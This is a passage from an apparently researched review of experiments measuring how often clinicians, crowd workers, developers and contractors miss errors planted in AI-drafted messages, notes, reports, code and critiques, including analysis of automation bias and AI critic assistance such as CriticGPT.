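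A yes doesn't prove that the worker had found the planted error, because 15.5% of those who saw clean reasoning also answered yes. A simple correction is to assume that people who overlooked the error still answered yes at that rate. If $p$ is the share who answered yes to flawed reasoning, $f$ is the share who did so for clean reasoning, and $d$ is the share who really noticed the error, then

$$p = d + (1 - d)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{p - f}{1 - f}$$

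| Planted error | Answered yes | Miss rate | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 61% | 72% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 31% | 37% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 34% | 40% |

The correction matters most for omissions, where a large part of the apparent catches came from people who would have objected even without the planted error. Badly planted errors can explain only a few of the misses, since two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of the altered texts. But the workers made a single quick judgement, which Park and colleagues don't claim was a thorough review. A paid reviewer who had to check every sentence would presumably have caught more.

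The wording of the question may also have inflated the miss rate for omissions. A worker who noticed that the reasoning skipped something important could still reasonably answer that it contained no factual or logical error.

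## How often do clinicians miss errors planted in AI-drafted messages and notes?

In a 2025 simulation, doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. One might expect doctors to miss far fewer errors than the crowd workers who checked a model's moral reasoning, because doctors know medicine and are responsible for what they send, while the crowd workers had no special training and nothing depended on their answers. Doctors seem to have done considerably better with radiology reports and clinical notes, in experiments where finding errors was their only task.

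### Eighteen draft replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A patient writes to the doctor through an online patient portal, a language model drafts a reply, and the doctor edits and sends it. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025.

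They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician got 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, and edited the drafts before "sending" them to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained an error:

- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
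- One answered a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with general advice about stomach viruses.

A physician who knows the right name or the current guidance can find the first two errors by reading the draft. The advice about stomach viruses could be sensible for another child, so to see that it was wrong, the physician had to go back to the patient's message and recognise what the symptoms meant.

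The researchers checked whether each physician's edits had removed the error before the message went out, as PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains in its summary of the study. An incomplete repair didn't count, since the figures cover everyone who "insufficiently addressed" an error, in the wording of the medical reference service epocrates. The choice of standard matters as much here as it did in the invented example of the lease:

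| A physician has caught the error if she... | Misses per error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| edits the draft in any way | 7 to 9 of 20 | 35–45% |
| removes the error | 13 to 15 of 20 | 65–75% |

For each flawed draft, between four and eight physicians edited the draft but left the error in. Some may have noticed the error but assumed, for example, that the patient would understand a misspelled medicine name.

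PcMED Project reports an average miss rate of 66.6%, but its counts for the separate errors imply a rate of at least 67.5%. Of the 20 physicians, 15 missed the ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed each of the other three errors, for a total of at least 54 misses out of 80. The two counts may have used slightly different definitions, but the discrepancy is too small to matter in a study of 20 people, where chance alone could move each rate by much more.

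Only one of the 20 physicians fixed all four errors, yet 15 agreed afterwards that the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a message with an error in it. In the same survey, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 70% called them accurate. The programmers who handed in faulty code from a coding agent were similarly confident.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Medical Economics lists several other explanations from the paper, including fatigue and a tendency to stop looking for alternatives once the AI has offered a plausible diagnosis. These are all reasonable, but because a single group of doctors reviewed the same drafts, the results can't show which is right, or whether the drafts made the doctors worse at all. A tired doctor writing her own reply might also mistake ketoacidosis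 for a stomach bug. To find out how often that happens, the researchers would have needed a second group that answered the same messages without drafts.

Doctors seem to treat drafts more critically in real use, which is some evidence that the simulation overstates how readily they accept them. In the simulation, physicians sent more than a third of the flawed drafts unchanged. In pilots at working clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those before sending, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one live study of 10,679 replies, in which physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In the published examples, they kept the pleasantries but rewrote much of the substance. However, doctors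 can edit a draft without catching its error, as the table above shows, and these studies had no list of known errors to check the edits against.

### Visit notes

Language models are also used in *AI scribes*, which listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note for the medical record. The doctor then reviews and signs the note. A limited search found no experiment that planted errors in AI-written discharge summaries and counted how many of them doctors caught. For visit notes, it found a test that used models as reviewers, but none that used doctors.

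Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of visit notes, each with one intact note and one containing a single planted error. They tested eight designs of a *judge*, a model that reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed note lower than the intact one 79% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did far worse when a fact was missing. These scores somewhat overstate how well the judges would do in ordinary review, where a doctor has only one note and must decide whether it is wrong without an intact version to compare it with.

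The work that went into the test notes may be more useful for judging other studies. Fox and colleagues had hoped to start from clinician-written notes in two public collections of consultations. But all 98 notes they audited had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, and they accept that a concise note can legitimately leave out things that came up in conversation. Still, an answer key that listed only the planted error in such a note would be far from complete.

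Deleting a fact cleanly was also hard, because about a third of the facts (574 of 1,791) appeared in more than one place in a note. The researchers tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and 55 of those attempts failed a check by a panel of models, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. Including those 55 in the test would have made its miss rates unreliable.

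Better evidence about doctors' notes comes from speech recognition, an older technology that turns dictation into text. According to *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-drafted records, human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, about one in eight of the notes with a significant error still had one after review. That is far better than the result for patient messages. One likely reason is that a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so readers notice it, while a language model's mistakes usually come in sentences that read well. The speech-recognition errors also occurred naturally and were not selected to be hard to find.

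### Radiology reports

A radiology report describes what a scan shows and ends with an *impression*, the radiologist's conclusion. For *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for scoring such reports, four board-certified radiologists read chest and abdomen reports in which the researchers had planted up to seven errors. Two of the radiologists read each report, without knowing how many errors it contained.

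| Errors planted in the report | Errors logged per reading | Implied share missed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | – |
| 1–2 | 1.3 | 0–35% |
| 3–4 | 2.7 | 10–33% |
| 5–7 | 4.2 | 16–40% |

The last column is a rough estimate. The radiologists logged 4.2 errors per report in the bottom row, so they missed 16% if every report had five planted errors and 40% if every report had seven. This assumes that each logged error was a different planted one. If some were natural flaws, the radiologists missed more of the planted errors than the table shows. But they raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of clean reports, so they weren't just guessing.

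The researchers designed every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists considered only 29% of all the errors they logged to be significant. They judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant, because an extra finding is often benign. Someone reviewing a report for real use might well notice such an error and leave it in. A study that counted only corrections, as Biro and colleagues' did, would record that as a miss.

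In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, four language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, missed an average of 12% of numerical errors, 17% of words wrongly left out or put in, 25% of typing errors, 27% of contradictions between the findings and the impression, and 30% of errors of interpretation. These percentages are out of date because newer models perform better. The order is still plausible, since recognising a wrong interpretation takes more medical knowledge than recognising an impossible measurement.

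Two doctors who checked human-written clinical texts from part of the MEDEC test set judged most of them correctly. Those doctors and the radiologists knew they were looking for errors, and many or most of the texts they read had one. The primary care physicians had 18 patients to answer, and 14 of the 18 drafts were fine. This difference in task probably explains much of the gap between the studies, though the errors also differed.

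Real drafts may contain errors more often than those in the message simulation, where 22% did. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study to the work by Fox and colleagues, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes. But in a sample of those notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard applied.

### Deliberately wrong advice

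Researchers have also studied how doctors make diagnoses when a model gives them wrong advice. Relying too readily on such advice is called *automation bias*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour AI course that included practice in judging AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

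| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages seem to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice were right on about 62% of the other three (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), almost 30 points below the comparison group. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who saw the flawed advice was presumably larger.

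But the comparison group had correct advice on every case, which will have helped some participants, so part of the gap comes from missing that help rather than from being misled. To show that wrong advice is worse than none, the trial would have needed a third group without ChatGPT.

These figures measure how good the doctors' final diagnoses were, not how often doctors missed the model's errors. Suppose a patient has chest pain and breathlessness from a clot in the lung, and the model suggests acid reflux. One doctor never opens the advice and makes the right diagnosis, but she hasn't caught an error. Another had already settled on reflux before she read the advice, so it changed nothing. A third sees that reflux can't be right but doesn't think of a clot, so she gets a low score even though she caught the model's mistake. In a draft message, by contrast, an error reaches the patient unless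 somebody removes it.

How often do doctors make the model's mistake without its help? Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had a way to estimate this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but showed its suggested diagnoses in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if she could see the suggestion, and 38.8% of the time if she couldn't. Most of the apparent deference was thus ordinary error. The correction for false alarms in the study of moral reasoning works here too:

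$$\frac{55.8 - 38.8}{100 - 38.8} \approx 28\%$$

By this estimate, about 28% of the doctors who would otherwise have avoided a mistake made it after seeing the assistant's wrong suggestion. The estimate is uncertain because the 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). This also isn't a planted-flaw study, because the assistant made the errors itself, on cases the researchers had picked for their difficulty. Seeing the assistant's suggestions helped overall. The doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

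The largest effects come from an experiment that didn't use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
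|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A mammogram rating is a single category on a short scale, so a reader torn between two neighbouring categories can easily choose the suggested one. The physicians in Pakistan had to work through a whole case and justify their diagnosis, which may be part of why bad advice affected them less.

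Warnings can reduce the damage somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Unlike in the Pakistani study, everyone got the same flawed advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other models rated the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. The overall score doesn't show which of the two cues helped, or whether the physicians rejected more bad advice or accepted more good advice.

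### Signing a draft and labelling training data

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes the clinician who reviews a model's output as the "final filter". A rater who labels training data has a similar role, but the conditions differ enough that doctors' miss rates don't directly apply to raters.

A rater often chooses the better of two answers, and comparing them can make an error easier to notice than it is in the single draft a doctor usually has to edit and send. If one answer attributes a child's symptoms to a stomach virus and the other tells the parents to take the child to hospital at once, the rater can see from the disagreement what to check. The comparison doesn't help in this way if both answers make the same mistake.

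The doctor often knows things that aren't in the text. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial AI scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call knows that she didn't examine anybody, but a rater who saw only the note would have no reason to doubt that an examination took place.

Raters may have more time than clinicians. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note, while OpenAI's contractors typically spent more than ten times as long on a short program. That much time is probably unusual for a rater, and people who compare everyday chatbot answers presumably work much faster. Hospitals also often introduce AI drafts to reduce workload, and AHRQ points out that clinicians may have to review the drafts less carefully to get that benefit.

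A doctor has more at stake than a rater, because her mistake can injure a patient and she is answerable for it. A rater's mistake is one label among many, and other raters may outvote it if they don't all make the same one. The message simulation was closer to a rater's job in this way, since the patients were fictitious. Doctors may well be more careful with real patients. But these doctors had the medical training to recognise ketoacidosis, and 15 of 20 still sent the message without fixing the error. A rater without that training would probably miss it at least as often, however much time she had.

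## Which flaws are missed most, and why?

The doctors missed each of the four errors in the patient messages about equally often. Differences between flaws were much larger in other experiments. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants caught the easiest defect, but almost nobody caught the hardest.

To catch a flaw, a reviewer has to look at the relevant passage and then recognise that something is wrong with it. As a rough model, suppose she looks closely at a share $a$ of the flawed passages and recognises a share $r$ of the flaws she looks at. Then

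$$\text{miss rate} = 1 - a r$$

If a reviewer examines 60% of the flawed passages and recognises 80% of the flaws in them, she misses 52% of all the flaws. If she had time to examine every passage, she would still miss 20%, perhaps because she doesn't know enough to see what is wrong. The kind of flaw, the wording, the reviewer's expertise and her effort can each affect the share of passages she examines, the share of flaws she recognises in them, or both.

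### Missing information

Suppose a patient tells his doctor that his father died of a heart attack at 45. If the AI-written note says there is no heart disease in the family, the doctor can compare that false sentence with what she remembers. If the note doesn't mention the family at all, every sentence in it may be true. To notice the gap, she has to go back over the conversation and check whether each important point is in the note. She also has to decide whether the gap matters, because a good note leaves out most of what people said.

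In a study by Park and colleagues, crowd workers checking a model's moral reasoning missed omissions almost twice as often as contradictions or invented details. The wording of the question may have exaggerated this gap.

The evidence from clinical notes is less direct. O'Kane and colleagues conclude from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot, for the reason just described. They don't report separate catch rates for omissions and false statements, and a limited search found no study that compared the two in the same notes.

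Omissions seem to be common in AI-written notes. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences. O'Kane and colleagues add that 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

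These rates aren't directly comparable, because a transcript is usually longer than the note. If a transcript had 200 sentences and its note had 50, one would expect about 1.2 serious omissions and 0.3 serious inventions. A doctor who only checked whether each sentence in that note was true could therefore overlook most of the serious errors. (If both texts had 50 sentences, the two kinds would be about equally frequent, at roughly 0.3 each.)

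Doctors are also used to incomplete records, so they have little reason to find another gap suspicious. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which nurses discussed patient problems aloud but left 50.5% of them out of the written record.

The closest clinical evidence on actual catch rates comes from images. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without prompts from an AI system. On the cancers that the system had failed to mark, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The cancers were equally visible both times, so the missing mark apparently made readers less likely to find them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, and a missing mark on an X-ray is only loosely comparable to a missing fact in a note.

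AI reviewers have also had trouble noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Every system missed the same seven, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

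Seven is more than one would expect by chance. The best systems from the five providers missed 29%, 40%, 43%, 58% and 70% of the errors. If every error were equally hard and the systems missed them independently, the share missed by all five would be

$$0.29 \times 0.40 \times 0.43 \times 0.58 \times 0.70 \approx 0.02$$

or about two of the 100. So the misses were concentrated in certain errors. But Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 were omissions, so the seven can't be turned into a miss rate for omissions. And since no human reviewers took part, this is only a parallel to the evidence about people.

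False statements also differ in how consistently people spot them. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowd workers who had passed a qualification test looked for natural flaws in summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.56 on whether a summary added something the source didn't support, but only 0.19 on whether it misrepresented something the source did contain. Low agreement means that one person often marked an error where another did not. But high agreement doesn't show that people found the errors, because reviewers who all overlook the same mistake also agree.

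### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied the tone of chatbot answers by giving hidden instructions to five models from 2023, all far weaker than current ones. The four instructions were to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple words, and to use technical language. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully marked a sample themselves to estimate how many answers really had errors.

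| Instruction to the model | Answers crowd workers marked as wrong | Answers researchers marked as wrong | Minimum share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If the researchers' estimate is right, the workers missed at least 91% (1 − 2.2/24.6) of the assertive answers with errors, and more if some of the answers they marked had no error. The table excludes answers in which the model refused the request.

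The researchers' samples were small. The percentages they reported are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so either percentage could easily be 10 points off. The more reliable finding is that workers marked fewer errors in assertive answers, although the researchers saw no sign that those answers contained fewer. Long words and technical terms made little difference to the share of errors missed, so difficult language doesn't seem to explain the effect.

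Individual workers may have done somewhat better than the table suggests. In the first experiment, four workers usually judged each answer and the researchers took the most common verdict. If they did the same here, an error counted as missed when only one of four workers noticed it.

The instruction also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. When one model was asked how to make sloe gin and told to sound unsure, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The errors also differed between versions because they occurred naturally rather than being planted. A cleaner experiment would plant the same false claim in two versions of an answer that differ only in how confident they sound.

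People's overall impression of an answer can also affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that belonged to a different question. The workers marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the question. So a good impression may well make people report fewer errors. Workers' ratings of assertiveness and quality rose together (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match), but this doesn't show that confidence caused the high ratings, because better answers may just sound more assertive.

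*Plausibility as Failure* describes other features that people took as signs of quality. Three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They tended to prefer long, formally structured answers with many references, and often didn't penalise references that were irrelevant or unreliable. One evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief".

In the last round, the evaluators were specifically asked on their form to report errors. One question was about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter but listed changes anyway, with documents to support them. None of the three evaluators reported a problem, even though they knew what the study was about.

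This evidence comes from only three evaluators, and it is correlational because no experiment changed an answer's length or references while keeping its content the same. Longer answers may have been more useful in some cases, and evaluators may have noticed faults they didn't write down. The finding about length does agree with work by Steyvers and colleagues, cited in the paper, which found that people trusted longer answers more even when they were less accurate.

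Whether people think the advice comes from a machine may matter less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Expertise

More experienced people generally miss fewer flaws, but how many fewer varies a lot. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between radiologists of different experience levels when the supposed AI system was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, and inexperienced ones 19.8%.

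Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more suspicious than it was. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

The experiment used images and suggested categories, not text from a language model, so its percentages can't establish how often experts miss errors in written answers. Readers would presumably have got some of these mammograms wrong without any suggestions, but the experiment had no such condition to show how many. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. If errors were rarer, readers might be less suspicious and miss a larger share of them.

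*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that included readings without AI. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. The AI system falsely flagged aneurysms on some scans, and the researchers counted how often readers still rated those scans as unremarkable.

| Readers | Unremarkable without AI | Unremarkable with a false AI finding |
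|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the three groups did equally well on these scans. The false findings apparently misled the inexperienced readers in many cases, while the number of scans that very experienced readers rated unremarkable didn't change. Experts did better here than in the mammogram experiment. But if the groups were equal in size, each had only three readers, so one unusually cautious or trusting person could have changed the results.

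There is also some evidence from text and code. In Wu and Aji's experiment, major factual errors lowered experts' ratings much more than crowd workers'. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers caught over three times as large a share of silent defects as beginners did. In both cases, experience may have helped people recognise a flaw once they looked at it, or helped them know where to look.

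All of these studies compared people who already differed in experience. The mammogram study varied whether the suggestion was right, but radiologists' experience could not be randomly assigned. Experienced people may also be more careful, more confident or better suited to the job, so experience alone may not explain the differences in their results.

Experimenters could randomly assign training instead. In the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, every physician had taken the same AI course. The trial shows that trained physicians still did worse with bad advice, but not whether the training reduced the damage.

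### Time and effort

A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned reviewers different amounts of time to check a model's output and counted the flaws they missed. This is surprising, since review time is one of the easiest things for an employer to change.

The evidence on whether extra review time helps is correlational. Programmers spent longer on the silent defects they fixed than on those they didn't, partly because the repair itself took time, and OpenAI's researchers blamed short reviews for many of their contractors' misses. Reviewers may also stop soon after finding an easy flaw, while others search for a hard one for a long time without success. This would make extra time look less useful than it is.

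*Plausibility as Failure* reports that evaluators relied more on length and other surface features as the tasks became denser. But the questions, the evaluation forms and the number of answers to check all changed between rounds, so the study can't separate the effect of effort from the effects of those changes.

Telling people what to look for is another way to direct their effort. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, some workers checked each answer for a list of errors before giving it an overall score, while others scored answers without seeing the list. The first group's scores followed the marked errors more closely. The researchers think the list influenced what people paid attention to, which is plausible, but these workers had marked the errors themselves, so their scores would probably have matched the marks better even if their attention hadn't changed. The comparison also doesn't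 show whether the list helped anyone find more errors.

AI assistance can change how hard people look. In the breast-screening experiment with unmarked cancers, readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI's prompts, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers varied whether readers had the AI and didn't test the effect of more time, but the result suggests that extra time may not help much if reviewers spend it on places the AI has already marked.

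## Does help from an AI critic lower the miss rate?

AI help can lower the miss rate because it is easier to check a problem that someone has pointed out than to find one. In the program where `[[]] * n` repeats a single list, an unassisted reviewer has to suspect on her own that the lists are linked. If a critique points this out, she can check it within a minute by editing one list and printing the others. This is presumably why reviewers of misleading summaries caught 45% of the intended flaws with a critic's help and only 27% without it.

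But critiques can also do harm. A reviewer may accept a complaint that is false, which adds a false alarm. She may also check the critic's points and stop there, and so miss a flaw that she would have found by herself. As a rough model, suppose the critic points out a share $c$ of the flaws, the reviewer accepts a share $k$ of those correct critiques, and she finds a share $u$ of the flaws that the critic left out. Then

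$$\text{assisted catch rate} = ck + (1 - c)u$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of flaws on her own, and a critic points out 40%. If she accepts all the correct critiques and still finds half of the remaining flaws, she catches 70%. If she relies on the critic and finds only 10% of the remaining flaws, she catches 46%, which is less than she would catch without help.

### Starting from an AI review

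The results of an experiment with 29 developers were closer to the second case. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues in 12 short programs. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional bugs. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and others by editing a review from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 at the time.

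The median review contained 50% of the planted issues in both conditions. ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of them on average, so the developers who started from those reviews apparently added little. If they had kept everything ChatGPT got right and searched for the rest as well as unassisted developers did, one would expect them to reach about 71%:

$$0.42 + 0.58 \times 0.50 = 0.71$$

The result for developers who had ChatGPT's reviews implies that they found only about 14% of the issues that ChatGPT had missed. This is a crude estimate, since it mixes medians with averages, and the issues that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. The comments also suggest that these developers' attention narrowed. Across 24 reviews in each condition, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for unassisted developers.

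The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Based on the published regression, ChatGPT's help could plausibly do anything from halving to doubling the odds of catching an issue. For someone who catches 50% of issues alone, that means a catch rate between about 33% and 66% with help.

Developers with ChatGPT's help did report more issues in total, 11.8 per review, compared with 7.7 without it. But two outside developers rated the extra issues ChatGPT raised as less severe than the planted ones, and the help saved no measurable time.

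In a third condition, developers received a supposedly AI-generated review that pointed out every planted issue and nothing else. They kept nearly all of it, so people seem willing to accept a critic's correct points. It's unclear whether they would have rejected false points, because the review didn't contain any.

*EduPanel* (2026) provides some evidence from an experiment with errors planted in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. Experts missed 71% of two-point errors, 59% of three-point errors and 45% of four-point errors. The damage was limited because they rarely revised their own ratings. Someone editing a pre-filled review has less protection, since a false comment stays in unless she deletes it.

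### Contractors with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues also gave some of OpenAI's contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

Other contractors scored each finished review on whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained an invented problem or a *nitpick* (a complaint too trivial to be worth making).

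Contractors with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than contractors without it. They also caught about as many bugs as the critic models did on their own, and far more than unassisted contractors did. So CriticGPT lowered the miss rate here, probably by a lot, although the published charts don't give exact percentages.

The contractors also filtered out some of the critic's mistakes. Their assisted reviews contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than the reviews people wrote alone. The contractors therefore seem to have kept some of the critic's false complaints, even though they were free to delete them.

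McAleese and colleagues also ran the comparison on naturally occurring bugs, using answers in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem. Raters preferred the assisted review to the unassisted one in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred the review CriticGPT wrote alone to the unassisted one in 62.8%.

| Review compared with an unassisted person's | Share of comparisons won | Rough 95% range |
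|---|---|---|
| Person with CriticGPT | 60.4% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | 58–67% |

The published ranges cover only 69%, about one standard error on each side, so the table widens them. The two results are too close to say which kind of review raters preferred, and they don't show that adding a person improved on the critic. Overall preference is also a rough measure of how many bugs a review catches, because raters considered style and usefulness too.

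### Catching more or inventing less

Critics that report more problems catch more bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues built a search method that lets them adjust how much the critic reports without retraining it:

1. The program makes the critic start by quoting a passage from the code, and the critic writes four alternative comments on passages it picks.
2. A reward model, trained to predict how highly contractors would rate a critique, scores the four. The program keeps the best two.
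3. The critic extends each of these with another quoted passage and comment, again in four versions. After four rounds there are $4 + 3 \times 8 = 28$ candidate critiques.
4. The program picks the candidate with the highest total score:

$$\text{total} = \text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much a critique's length counts in its favor. When $\lambda$ is low, the program picks a long critique only if the reward model rates it highly. When $\lambda$ is higher, the program can pick a longer critique with a somewhat lower rating, since the extra length may point out another bug. The researchers tried four values, which gave CriticGPT's critiques an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages. The longer critiques were more comprehensive but also contained more invented problems and nitpicks.

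For a given level of comprehensiveness, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote reviews with fewer spurious complaints than CriticGPT produced alone at any setting on this curve. This is the study's best evidence that the contractors improved the reviews, which they did mostly by deleting bad comments.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for RLHF, because collecting training data and training a model for each one was too expensive.

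For programmers who use a reviewer in their daily work, OpenAI has since made a choice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI's newer code reviewer deliberately lets some more bugs through in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They weigh the benefit of a comment against its costs. If $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ is what a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of checking it and $F$ is the further damage from a false alarm, the comment is worth showing when

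$$pS - V - (1 - p)F > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

Suppose it takes 5 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would take an hour to deal with later, the comment is worth showing when it has at least a 21% chance of being right (15/70). If the bug would take only 10 minutes, the comment needs at least a 75% chance (15/20). A critic should therefore include a comment about a serious bug even when the comment is probably wrong, but leave out most doubtful comments about small bugs.

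False alarms matter less in automated checks used during training, because no programmer has to read each complaint, so Trębacz and colleagues prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible there and tolerate more false alarms. Human raters who use a critic to label training data fall between these two cases. A missed flaw may lead to a wrong label, but false alarms take up the raters' expensive time and can make them mark down good answers.

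When OpenAI's reviewer commented on a change, the programmer altered the code in response 52.7% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many comments were correct, since programmers can ignore a valid comment or follow a bad one. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start to treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee. The risk is greater with a critic designed to omit uncertain comments, especially if people search less in the places it hasn't marked, as the developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues seem to have done.

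### When the critic can't find the bug either

In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues found no significant benefit from critiques. They took hard programming-competition problems and had a model repeatedly attempt each one until they had a program that passed the tests for correctness and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from the two, without running any code. Some also saw a critique of each program.

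Contractors did worse as the problems got harder, so a critic could have helped a lot. They did slightly better with critiques, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

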